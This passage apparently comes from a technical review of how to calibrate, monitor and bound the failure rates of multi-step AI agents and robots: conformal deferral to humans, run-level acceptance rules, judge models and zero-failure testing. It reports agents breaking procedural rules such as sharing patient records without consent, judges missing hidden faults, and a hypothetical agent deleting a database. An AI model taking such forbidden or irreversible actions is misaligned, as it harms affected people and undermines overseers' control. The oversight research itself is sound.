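When a task has no compact state like the list of disks, an agent has to summarise its work for the next one and may leave out something important. In Anchan and Sen's model, splitting a task helps only if the errors it avoids by keeping the context short outweigh those caused by imperfect summaries. They tested this by having agents check ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. A system that started a fresh agent every five transactions beat a single agent at all three lengths.

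Voting works less well when right answers can take many forms. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that a vote among five answers raised success by only 2 percentage points on short Python programming problems and by 0.5 points on a test of function calls. Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so correct answers split the vote. An agent choosing its next tool call often has several good options too, and someone would have to decide which ones count as the same vote.

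### What the predicted success rate rests on

MAKER lowers the error probability per step enough that a run of a million steps is likely to succeed. The predicted success rate for the whole run assumes that votes are independent. Sampling error in the estimate of p hardly affects this prediction. If 10 of 10,000 sampled answers were wrong, the 95% upper limit for the error rate would be about 0.17%, and with a lead of 3 the predicted success rate would fall only from 99.9% to 99.5%. A single move on which the model usually gives the same wrong answer would lower the success rate far more, and this calculation does not account for such moves.

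The prediction assumes independent votes, so it is not a distribution-free certificate. Calibrating on whole runs could provide one, but a 1% target needs 99 runs, which would take more than 300 million answers for the 20-disk puzzle.

An operator could also use split votes to decide when to ask for help, for example by having a person decide every move on which no answer leads by 3 after five votes. The million-step run had only a few such moves. But this rule would miss the moves on which the model is consistently wrong. Pushkin and Abbé's system accepts a move at once if all the first votes agree. On the longest puzzles for GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-235B, the first votes agreed on a wrong move so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first votes from 17 and 16, respectively, to 70.

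## A robot that asks for help: calibrating on whole tasks

Asking a person whenever votes disagree is sensible, but an operator using that rule still doesn't know how many runs will fail. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. Its guarantee covers the whole task rather than each step, so the operator knows what failure rate to expect over whole runs. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 build on it.

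### How the robot decides whether to ask

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then proposes four next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the options, labels them A to E and prompts the model for the correct letter. The probabilities the model gives to the five letters serve as its confidence in the five options.

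The method uses letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends on its length, so a long description can score lower than a short one that means the same. When Ren and colleagues calibrated on sentence probabilities instead, the robot had to ask for help every time in simulated tasks with vague amounts, such as "a few blocks", compared with 79% of the time with letters.

The conformal set contains every option whose confidence reaches a threshold. The robot acts alone only when the set contains exactly one option. Otherwise, such as when the set contains both bowls, it shows the set to a person, who picks the correct action or stops the robot if that action is missing. If the correct choice is "an option not listed here", the person says what to do instead.

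### One score for a whole task

For tasks with several steps, each calibration example is a whole task. A person marks the correct action at each step, and the recording continues as if the robot had taken it. The task's score is the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct action at any step. If the confidences in the correct actions are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the score is 0.4.

The threshold comes from these scores in the usual way. With 19 calibration tasks and a permitted failure rate of 10%, it is the second-lowest of the 19 scores. The robot uses the same threshold at every step of a new task.

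The proof starts with a robot that could see all the situations in a task at once. With five options at each of three steps, there are 125 possible sequences of actions. The robot could keep every sequence whose lowest confidence is at least the threshold c. The correct sequence would be among them with at least 90% probability, because a new task's score is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking of scores.

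A real robot cannot do this, because it does not see the second situation until it has finished the first step. It has to build a separate set at each step. But combining one action from each of these sets gives exactly the same sequences. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the confidences in the three actions of a sequence, then

the lowest of f₁, f₂ and f₃ is at least c exactly when f₁ ≥ c, f₂ ≥ c and f₃ ≥ c.

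With a threshold of 0.35, the correct actions in the example pass at all three steps, and the full set also includes the correct sequence. With a threshold of 0.5, the second action fails, and so does the sequence, because its lowest confidence is 0.4. Averaging the confidences would not allow the same step-by-step check. The average here is 0.67, but the robot could not calculate it at the second step, before the third confidence was available to make up for the 0.4.

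### Why dependence between steps does no harm

Each calibration task contributes a single number, so only the tasks have to be exchangeable. The steps within a task can depend on each other in any way. If an unclear instruction lowers the model's confidence at all three steps, the task still contributes one low score.

The calibration tasks contain only histories in which every earlier action was correct, although a robot in use can make mistakes. This is enough because each step has three possible outcomes. If the set contains only the correct action, the robot takes it. If it also contains other actions, the person picks the correct one. In both cases, every action in the history is still correct. If the set leaves out the correct action, the task counts as failed, so it no longer matters whether later situations resemble those in the calibration tasks.

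This also removes a general problem with deference thresholds, where changing the threshold changes the situations that follow. In KnowNo, the robot takes the correct action whether it acts alone or asks for help, as long as its set contains that action. Researchers can therefore use the same recorded tasks to evaluate any threshold.

Some tasks have several correct sequences, for example when the robot can pick up three blocks in any order. For these tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrate on one sequence, always taking the acceptable action in which the model has the most confidence. To stay on that sequence, a person who helps the robot has to choose the acceptable option that the model ranks highest, even if they would prefer another. The robot therefore lists the options in order of confidence.

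The basic guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. Ren and colleagues also give a stricter version for the particular set an operator has. If the operator calibrates on 400 tasks for a success rate of about 80%, there is a 99% chance of drawing a calibration set that gives a true rate of at least 75%.

### Sorting toy food

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step version of the method on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items onto two plates, one for food a simulated person liked and one for food they disliked. The language model had information about only some of the person's preferences, so it often had to guess or ask. They set the target success rate at 75%.

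The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, from most to least confident, until their total confidence exceeds a chosen threshold. This method doesn't guarantee a success rate, so they first adjusted its threshold in simulation until its planning error rate matched KnowNo's. They then ran 50 trials of each method on the real robot.

| | KnowNo | Simpler method | Never asking |
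|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a correct plan | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Tasks completed | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Average number of options in a set | 1.72 | 2.04 | – |
| Steps with a request for help | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Tasks with a request for help | 92% | 100% | 0% |

The success rate of 74% is close to the target, but with only 50 trials, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 60% to 84%. The experiment shows more clearly how much help the robot needed to meet the guarantee. It finished only four of 50 tasks without asking, even though each task had just three items and the guarantee allowed a quarter of all tasks to fail. If each task has three steps and the requests are independent, a 58% chance of asking at each step means that 93% of tasks include a request, almost exactly the 92% observed.

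Much of this help was unavoidable because nobody had told the model all the preferences. A worse model can ask for help even more often. In an experiment with single decisions, GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for. It still met the 85% target, with a correct plan in 87% of cases, but it asked for help in 86% of all cases. A version of PaLM 2, the model family used in the main experiments, asked in 67%.

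### Conditions behind the guarantee

The first condition is that the person always gives correct help. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo therefore does not address how to ask questions that are easy to answer. In the sorting experiment, the simulated person made no mistakes. A real person's mistakes would add to the permitted failure rate, and they accumulate over a run just as the agent's do. If an agent asks for help 100 times in a run and the person answers wrongly 1% of the time, independently, 63% of such runs contain at least one wrong answer.

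New tasks must also come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, and the text must describe the scene correctly. In the sorting experiment, the object detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues kept such items out of the same task. A robot in an ordinary kitchen could encounter them together.

Someone must know the correct action at every step of every calibration task. Labelling 400 tasks with several steps took about four hours, or 36 seconds per task. If each task had three steps, that is 12 seconds per step. At that rate, labelling 400 tasks of 1,000 steps would take more than 1,300 hours. For many software tasks, it would also be hard to say which actions are correct. An operator who can only judge results could instead calibrate a single score and use it to decide whether to accept a run or intervene.

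Finally, the robot must carry out its chosen action successfully. This made little difference in the sorting experiment, where the rates of correct plans and completed tasks differed by only one task in 50. It mattered more in a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, where each task needed a single decision. The robot had a correct plan in 87% of tasks, above the target of 85%, but completed only 76%.

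### The price of longer tasks

Calibrating on whole tasks takes advantage of any dependence between steps. If all the low confidences occur in the same 10% of tasks, a robot with a 90% target can keep a high threshold and accept failure in those tasks. Splitting a risk budget among the steps would require a lower threshold at every step, because the union bound has to hold even for the worst possible dependence.

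Calibrating on whole tasks helps little if the low confidences are spread independently over the steps. A 90% success rate over 1,000 steps then requires each set to contain the correct action with a probability of 0.9^(1/1,000), or about 99.99%. Splitting a 10% risk budget equally over the steps requires almost the same probability, so the threshold from whole-task calibration would be nearly as low as the one from an equal split, and the agent would ask for help very often.

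KnowNo's sets have the smallest possible average size if the model's confidences are true probabilities, but this does not minimise the number of requests for help, because a set of two options and a set of four each lead to one question. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a model to produce more single-action sets. Their training adds a penalty whenever the set contains the correct action but the model's confidence in a wrong one also exceeds the threshold. Because training changes the confidences, they recalculate the threshold as it proceeds, using KnowNo's worst-step score on 400 calibration tasks.

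A language model with one billion parameters controlled an agent on a small grid. The agent had six possible actions, such as turning left or picking up an object. Before training, every set contained all six actions, so the agent asked for help at every step. The next table compares ordinary training with the new method on 400 test tasks.

| Target success rate | Steps with help, ordinary training | Steps with help, new method | Tasks without any help, new method |
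|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

Between the first and last rows, the permitted failure rate falls almost fourfold, from 15% to 4%, while the share of steps with help rises thirteenfold. The advantage over ordinary training also nearly disappears. A robot that asked for help on 9.7% of steps would make about 97 requests in a run of 1,000 steps. A guarantee for a run that long would need a lower threshold than these short tasks did.

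The agent's success rate was 97%, well above the 85% target. One possible reason is that a plan can reach the goal without following the labelled route. In another test, Wang and colleagues kept the same threshold but used smaller grids with different objects. At a target of 95%, the agent succeeded in 98.1% of 80 tasks and asked for help at 6% of steps. The theory's guarantee does not cover a new kind of task, and the smaller grids may have been easier.

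### The worst stage of a pipeline

Kotte's PASC, which Li recommends when joint calibration is possible, applies the same calculation to pipelines. It gives each past case the score of its worst stage and uses one threshold for all stages. The proof is the same as KnowNo's, with the highest error score in place of the lowest confidence. Ren and colleagues had already proved a joint guarantee for several stages in 2023, although Kotte presents the reduction to a single score as new and writes that KnowNo does not cover several stages jointly.

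Kotte tested PASC on a pipeline that finds names in news texts, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base and assigns it one of 18 types. With 1,000 calibration texts and a target of 90%, all three stages passed the threshold in 96.4% of test texts. Splitting the risk budget equally among the stages gave 93.4%, and giving each stage its own 90% threshold gave 86.5%. At a target of 80%, PASC reached only 76.6%, while equal shares reached 88.7%.

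The scores in this experiment measure the models' confidence in their own top answers rather than in the correct ones, so a confident mistake counts as a success. These figures therefore do not show how often the pipeline was right, and the experiment tests the arithmetic of combining scores more than the pipeline's reliability.

A single threshold also requires scores that are roughly comparable across steps. If a model is always less confident at one stage, that stage lowers the threshold for all the others. *ENCP* (2026), a method for robots that follow spoken or written directions through a building, rescales the score at each step by a measure of the robot's confidence before taking the worst score. With the chosen probability, its sets contain the correct action at every step of a route, even when routes differ in length. The rescaling also helps thresholds transfer from one navigation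 model to another.

### Replacing some of the help

*CPNav* (2026) uses the worst-step score for a robot that searches unfamiliar buildings for an object. When its set contains several directions, the robot tries them in order of confidence instead of asking for help, and walks back if one leads nowhere. The guarantee requires that one of the candidate routes leads to the goal, that the robot carries out its actions reliably, and that it has enough steps to try everything in its sets. Backtracking would not work for an agent choosing between two recipients for an email, because sending it to the wrong one is an absorbing failure.

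In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) address KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each with a learned simulation and describes the results in words. A model then chooses among the descriptions and a "none of the above" option. If several options remain in the set, the robot asks the person what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take the controls and later learns from the correction.

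Yuan and colleagues calibrated this system on 80 tasks with two or three decisions each, at a target of 85%. When the robot had to put a cup into one of two bins, people intervened at 6% of steps, counting a question as one step, compared with 10% for a version of DAgger in which a person watches and decides when to intervene. The guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what the movements would do. Learning from corrections also changes the robot's behaviour, so they recalibrate afterwards.

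The calibration unit can also be a conversation. *Conf-Gen* (2026) calibrates a chatbot that asks for clarification before it answers an ambiguous question. The method guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the question is clear by the time the chatbot answers. A higher probability requires more clarifying questions. The guarantee does not cover whether the answer is right.

### Handing steps to a stronger model

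Several systems from 2026 hand difficult steps to a larger language model instead of a person. Their thresholds control cost but do not guarantee a failure rate over whole runs. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent on a small model and passes a decision to a large one when the small model's uncertainty is high. It sets the threshold to give a desired average number of large-model calls per run.

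In the simulated household ALFWorld, a small model (Qwen3-80B) matched a large one (GPT-5.2) when it handed about 15% of its decisions to the larger model. The small model alone had a success rate of 68.3%, and the large model alone 78.3%. Using the best uncertainty measure to choose which decisions to hand over gave a success rate of 80.8%. Handing over decisions at random gave 77.0%, so most of the gain came from using the large model rather than from choosing when to use it.

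Piatrashyn and colleagues calibrated on runs in which only the small model acted. When the large model takes some of the steps, later situations and their uncertainty scores change, so the number of calls differs slightly from the plan. KnowNo avoids this because its calibration histories contain the correct actions rather than the agent's own. But it needs a score for each possible action, which can take a lot of computation when an agent has many to choose from.

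Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, tested a similar system on 100 tasks with calendars, email, files and search, which took 4.1 steps on average. The small model alone succeeded in 48% of runs and a larger model alone in 82%. When the system handed 30% of the actions to the larger model, 69% of runs succeeded. Choosing the 30% at random gave 60%, but the sample is small enough that the difference could be due to chance. Younesi states that the thresholds have no formal guarantee. A success rate per action is also a poor guide to whole runs, because with 84% of actions correct, only about 50% of four-step runs would succeed if errors were independent and any error ruined the run.

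*LEASH*, by Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), uses KnowNo's calculation for a different purpose. A weaker agent starts a computer-use task, and a stronger one takes over for the rest of the task once the weaker agent's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Since a single uncertain step is enough to trigger the handover, they set the threshold from the highest uncertainty in each past run. This controls the share of runs handed over, but not the share that fail. With one of the weaker models, the system completed 73.7% of tasks, about as many as Claude Opus 5 did alone (72.9%), at 19% lower cost.

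Calibrating these systems on correct actions would not be enough to give them KnowNo's guarantee, because the larger model also makes mistakes. On its own, it failed in 18% of Younesi's runs and about 22% of the ALFWorld runs with GPT-5.2. The more often an agent asks the larger model for help, the more it behaves like that model, so even asking at every step would not bring its failure rate below the larger model's own.

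## Agents that search and use tools: accepting or rejecting a whole run

KnowNo requires someone to mark the correct action at every step of the calibration tasks. For an agent that searches documents and calls tools, it is often easier to judge whether anything went wrong in a finished run. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses such judgments to calibrate a single decision per run, whether to accept the result or intervene, for example by passing the task to a person.

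### From step scores to a threshold

While the agent works, the software gives every step a risk score between 0 and 1. For a search, the score can be one minus the confidence that the retrieved text is relevant. For a tool call, it can reflect error messages or disagreement between tools. For the synthesis step, in which the agent writes its answer, it can measure how poorly the evidence supports that answer. If the T steps have scores S₁ to S_T, the score of the run is

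S = 1 − (1 − S₁) × (1 − S₂) × … × (1 − S_T).

Step scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05 give a run score S of 0.40. If the step scores were true and independent probabilities of failure, S would be the probability that at least one step fails. The guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption, so a poor score makes the rule less useful but not invalid. In long runs, S mostly reflects length, since 1,000 steps with a score of 0.01 each give an S of 0.99996. Opoku and Banahene also allow a weighted average.

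Calibration requires n past runs with a verdict on each, from human reviewers, known right answers or checking programs. A run is faulty if any of its steps failed. The method chooses the largest candidate threshold λ for which

(1 + number of faulty past runs with a score of at most λ) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

This applies conformal risk control to complete runs, and the added 1 again accounts for the next run. With 199 past runs and a target of 5%, the threshold may let through at most nine faulty runs, since (9 + 1)/200 = 5%.

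By the theorem, if complete runs are exchangeable, the probability that a new run is both accepted and faulty is at most α. The proof comes from Angelopoulos and colleagues. Suppose we knew the verdicts on all n + 1 runs, including the new one, and chose the largest threshold at which at most a share α of them is both accepted and faulty. This threshold does not depend on the order of the runs, and the new run is equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of being accepted and faulty is at most α. The actual rule counts the new run as accepted and faulty, so its threshold is never higher than this one. Lowering the threshold cannot add accepted runs, so the bound still holds.

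As in KnowNo, the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the run contributes only one score and one verdict. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies the same rule to single fields of a tool call, with a separate threshold for each kind of field. Its guarantee covers one field at a time, so an operator would again have to add up the error rates to get a guarantee for a whole run.

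### Failures that the final answer does not show

A customer service agent can refund the correct amount without first checking whether the customer is eligible. Its reply is then the same as if it had followed the rules. For a rule that accepts or rejects runs,

P(accepted and faulty) = P(accepted, answer wrong) + P(accepted, answer right, earlier step failed).

Calibrating on verdicts about final answers limits only the first term on the right.

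The second term can be large. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care. The agent broke a procedural rule in 254 (28%) of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome. Most often it lacked a necessary permission, such as the patient's consent to share records. Claude Opus 5 reached all the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but it both reached them and followed the procedure in only 52.5% of its runs.

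Language models that check runs have the same blind spot if they read only the reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, a model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it had detected nothing. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. But it often missed invented promises in the reply itself. It always flagged one of the four promises tested, but flagged the other three only once in 42 cases. If an operator uses such a model's verdicts for calibration, the guarantee covers what the model flags, which may differ from what went wrong.

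The verdicts determine what the guarantee covers, though Opoku and Banahene attribute the blind spot to scores that depend only on the final answer. If the verdicts cover the whole run and runs are exchangeable, a threshold on a final-answer score is also valid. However, it must reject far more good runs, because the score does not separate them from runs with a hidden fault.

### Results when the tasks get harder

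Opoku and Banahene set the thresholds on a stable stream of tasks and then made the tasks harder, with worse search results and, in most experiments, less reliable tools. This deliberately breaks exchangeability, so the theorem above does not cover the results. They compared a rule based on the final answer, a fixed threshold on the whole-run score, and the full method, which gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current one. The target was 8%. The table below shows the share of runs after the change that were accepted and faulty, with the share of runs rejected in brackets. For the two simulations, the figures in brackets also include the easier tasks before the change.

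| Experiment | Final answer only | Whole run, fixed threshold | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chain of tools | 10.4% (57%) | 1.3% (64%) | 0.6% (68%) |
| Simulated search and tool use | 10.4% (75%) | 0.4% (81%) | 0.3% (85%) |
| Search in public texts | 31.7% (45%) | 0.0% (68%) | 0.0% (69%) |
| Question answering with search | 12.2% (59%) | 1.0% (55%) | 1.0% (58%) |
| Live agent | 35.5% (56%) | 22.9% (–) | 5.5% (86%) |

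In the first four experiments, scoring the whole run stayed well below the target, and in question answering it rejected fewer runs than the final-answer rule. In the live benchmark, the fixed threshold let through almost three times the permitted share. A rule based on retrieval alone did better, at 14.5%. Scoring the whole run therefore does not protect an operator if the threshold comes from easier tasks.

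The live agent retrieves passages from SQuAD, a public collection of questions and texts, sometimes calls a counting tool, and checks whether the passage supports its answer. It makes no calls to a commercial language model, so the benchmark shows little about the failures of current agents. Its tasks were also extremely hard for it. Searches failed in 91.4% of them, so at most 8.6% of runs can have been free of faults. Per 1,000 tasks, the published rates imply:

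| | Final answer only | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted runs | 436 | 136 |
| Accepted and faulty | 355 | 55 |
| Accepted and free of faults | 81 | 81 |
| Faulty share of accepted runs | 81% | 40% |

The full method rejected 300 more faulty runs than the final-answer rule and accepted just as many good ones. It accepted nearly every good run, so most of its 864 interventions were due to the agent's faulty runs rather than an overcautious rule. The final-answer rule did better than chance, since 81 of the 436 runs it accepted were good, compared with about 37 if it had accepted 436 runs at random. But the other 355 were faulty, and the target allowed only 80.

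### Accepted and faulty, or faulty once accepted

On the live benchmark, the method met its target of 8% even though 40% of the accepted runs were faulty, because it limits the share of all runs that are both accepted and faulty. The faulty share of accepted runs can be as high as the target α divided by the share of runs accepted. With a target of 5%, up to 25% of the accepted runs may be faulty if the rule accepts 20% of runs, and all of them may be faulty if it accepts only 5%.

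The same gap appears with real language models. Chen and Li (2026) note it in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, where they apply this selection rule to mathematics problems, with one complete model response as the unit. On the Omni-MATH benchmark, with a target of 6.5%, a system based on Qwen3-8B submitted wrong answers to 5.8% of all problems. But it submitted answers to only 22.5% of problems, so about 26% of its submitted answers were wrong.

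An operator would want to limit the failure rate over all tasks, which equals the accepted-and-faulty rate if a person completes every rejected task correctly and the agent's rejected attempts do no harm. Someone deciding whether to rely on an accepted result needs the share of accepted runs that are faulty.

The share of accepted runs that are faulty is harder to control, partly because it doesn't always fall as the threshold becomes stricter. If the run with the lowest score is faulty and the next nine are fine, accepting all ten gives a faulty share of 10%, while accepting only the lowest-scoring run gives 100%. The proof above therefore doesn't work here. Other methods do limit this share. For example, *SCOPE* (2026) does so for language models that compare pairs of answers.

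No method can avoid a minimum number of rejections. Suppose a share μ of runs is faulty and a rule rejects a share r. Even if every rejected run is faulty, a share μ − r of all runs is faulty and accepted. To keep the faulty share of accepted runs, (μ − r)/(1 − r), at or below α, the rule needs

r ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Kotte (2026) recommends in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* checking this limit before calibrating. With μ at 91.4% and α at 8%, at least 90.7% of runs must be rejected to keep the faulty share of accepted runs to 8%. The live benchmark's rejection rate of 86.4% was too low for that, however good the score. Keeping runs that are both accepted and faulty to 8% of all runs requires rejecting only 83.4%.

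Certifying a limit on the share of accepted runs that are faulty also takes more data, because only accepted runs count as evidence. Chen and Li calculate that certifying a 10% limit at 90% confidence, with ten candidate thresholds, requires at least 44 accepted answers, even if none is wrong. On Omni-MATH they could certify a limit in only 3 of 72 cases, and in all three the limit was 30%.

### Intervening before the run is over

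The calculation counts a rejected run as harmless, whatever the agent did before. If an agent deletes a database and the run is then rejected for its high risk score, the deletion adds nothing to the measured risk. Vasudevan and colleagues give two examples of irreversible actions in patient care: submitting an appeal and releasing records to the wrong party. For such absorbing failures, the guarantee limits the run failure rate only if the actions take effect after the run is accepted, for example when the agent prepares drafts and the software sends them later.

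Stopping a run early does not weaken the bound, provided that a stopped run counts as rejected. Each further step can only raise the combined score S, so if S exceeds the threshold partway through, the rule would also have rejected the finished run. A weighted average can fall again if later steps have low scores, so stopping a run when the average exceeds the threshold may discard runs that the rule would have accepted. This cannot increase the accepted-and-faulty rate.

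Opoku and Banahene also suggest that the agent could search again or call a safer tool when the risk gets too high. The calibration set does not contain runs that continue after such a repair, so the guarantee no longer covers them. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* likewise separates thresholds that only filter a model's output from those that change what an agent does. To restore the guarantee, an operator would have to fix the trigger for repairs beforehand and collect calibration runs in which the agent already follows the repair rule.

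Restarting from scratch also uses up the risk budget. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of being accepted and faulty and a 15% chance of being accepted and correct, independently of earlier attempts. With one retry after a rejection, the chance of accepting a faulty run rises to 5% + 0.8 × 5% = 9%. If the agent keeps trying until the rule accepts a run, the chance is 25%, which is the faulty share of accepted runs.

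### When new runs differ from old ones

To deal with drift, the full method gives each past run a weight wᵢ that increases with its similarity to the current run, as measured by features such as the request, the search results and the tool calls. Unequal weights make the data worth fewer runs. The effective number is

n_eff = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²),

which equals n for equal weights and n/2 if half of the runs have weight zero and the rest are equal. The theorem for this case requires the weighted share of accepted and faulty past runs to be at most α − ε, where

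ε = √(ln(m/δ) / (2 × n_eff)),

m is the number of candidate thresholds, and δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. The risk is then at most α + L × W. Here W is the distance between the weighted past runs and the current ones, and L is the most that the risk can change per unit of distance.

Nobody knows L or W in advance, but an operator can estimate W from the features of current runs and L from how failure rates varied among past runs. The bound holds only if L also applies to conditions that have not occurred yet. If a tool starts to fail in a way that the chosen features don't capture, both estimates can stay low while the risk rises. In a test on simulated tasks, the estimated margin for drift and limited data had a median of 67.5 percentage points, against a target of 8%. Opoku and Banahene therefore treat the margin as a warning signal rather than a guarantee.

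The correction for limited data, ε, can exceed the target by itself. In the live benchmark, with n_eff averaging about 321 and δ = 10%, ε is below the target of 8 percentage points only if there are at most six candidate thresholds. With seven or more, even a threshold that rejects every run would not meet the theorem's condition. The theorem therefore probably would not have guaranteed the 5.5% rate measured in the experiment.

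In earlier work on weighting, Angelopoulos and colleagues showed in 2022 that weighting keeps the guarantee exact if one knows how much more or less common each kind of case has become. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) does not require this knowledge, but its weights must not depend on the data, and its bound grows with the difference between old and new cases. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) addresses drift that the threshold itself can cause.

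Recalibrating on new data is a more dependable remedy when an operator can get the data. When Chen and Li applied thresholds calibrated on one set of mathematics problems to the harder Omni-MATH set, a system based on Qwen3.5-4B submitted wrong answers to 9.8% of problems under a tight length limit and 12.8% under a looser one. After recalibration on 300 Omni-MATH problems, those rates fell to 3.7% and 5.8%, both below the 6.5% target.

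ToolChain-CRC also includes an alarm for use during a run. It keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises after steps with more loss than the target allows, and triggers an intervention when it reaches 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, the probability of a false alarm is at most δ while the risk is acceptable, but the probability of missing a failure has no such limit. None of the experiments tests the alarm.

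The alarm needs the actual loss at each step, but the audits that supply these losses for calibration happen after the run. It would therefore work mainly where a program can check a step immediately. It also reacts slowly to isolated failures. With a target failure rate of 8%, one failed step can multiply the running score by at most 1/0.08 = 12.5, because a larger factor would raise the score on average even at an acceptable failure rate. An alarm with a 5% false alarm rate goes off when the score reaches 20, so at least two steps must fail to trigger it.

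## How many runs it takes to certify a low failure rate: driverless cars and rare model behaviour

KnowNo and ToolChain-CRC allow any dependence between steps because they treat each run as a single data point. But a run of 1,000 steps then provides only one data point, and establishing a low failure rate takes many.

### Runs without a single failure

Suppose an operator wants to show that at most 0.1% of an agent's runs fail. If exactly 0.1% failed, independently, the probability of n successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. Once this is 5% or less, an agent that misses the target has at most a 5% chance of producing such a record, so the operator can claim 95% confidence. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives

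n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) = 2,994.2,

so the operator needs 2,995 runs without a failure. For other low rates p, the number is roughly 3/p. If one run fails, the test has to include about 4,740 runs instead.

An agent that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing this test. To have a 90% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure, an agent must fail in no more than about one run in 28,000.

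Conformal methods have a similar limit, because n calibration runs cannot support an error level below 1/(n+1).

| Target failure rate | Minimum calibration runs for a conformal threshold | Failure-free runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99,999 | 299,572 |

The conformal numbers are smaller because the conformal guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 999 runs, the threshold is the highest of their scores. The chance that more than 0.1% of new runs exceed it is the chance that all 999 scores fell in the lower 99.9% of the distribution, which is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or 37%. To keep this chance to at most 5%, an operator again needs 2,995 runs.

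Counting steps instead of runs does not by itself reduce the amount of testing needed. In runs of 1,000 steps, a run failure rate of 0.1% corresponds to a constant failure probability of about one in a million per step. Showing that the rate is no higher than this takes about three million steps without a failure, which is again 2,995 runs. Step data reduce the testing needed only if they show more than the absence of failures, such as how close the agent came to one.

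### How far a driverless car must drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars, with a mile in place of a run. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe, they would have to drive

ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

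without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

This distance is a minimum, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have about three deaths over it. Estimating that fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. The last column below shows how far cars 20% safer than human drivers must travel to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that they are safer.

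| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to match it | Miles to demonstrate an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

By June 2026, the ride-hailing company Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

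| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even the upper end of a 95% interval around a count of three is only about nine. Demonstrating a difference this large takes far fewer miles than demonstrating the 20% improvement in the RAND study. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a 50% reduction takes a tenth as many miles to demonstrate as a 20% reduction.

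There is now clear evidence that Waymo's cars have lower rates of crashes with injuries, serious injuries or deployed airbags than the average human driver on surface streets in these cities. Waymo publishes the comparison itself, but its crash counts come from reports required by the federal regulator, and other researchers can reproduce the results. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the injury-crash rate for its cars would still be about 74% lower.

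Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of deaths alone, and it counts them together with serious injuries. At the national rate in the RAND study, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even driving that distance without a death would have fallen just short of the study's minimum. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and the cities have little snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's cars can also contact a person for information in unusual situations, so these rates include the effect of that help.

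### Forecasting the worst query from near misses

Language models answer so many queries that very rare failures can matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a behaviour with a probability of one in a million may still occur thousands of times a day. Measuring a probability of one in 100,000 by direct counting takes about a million samples.

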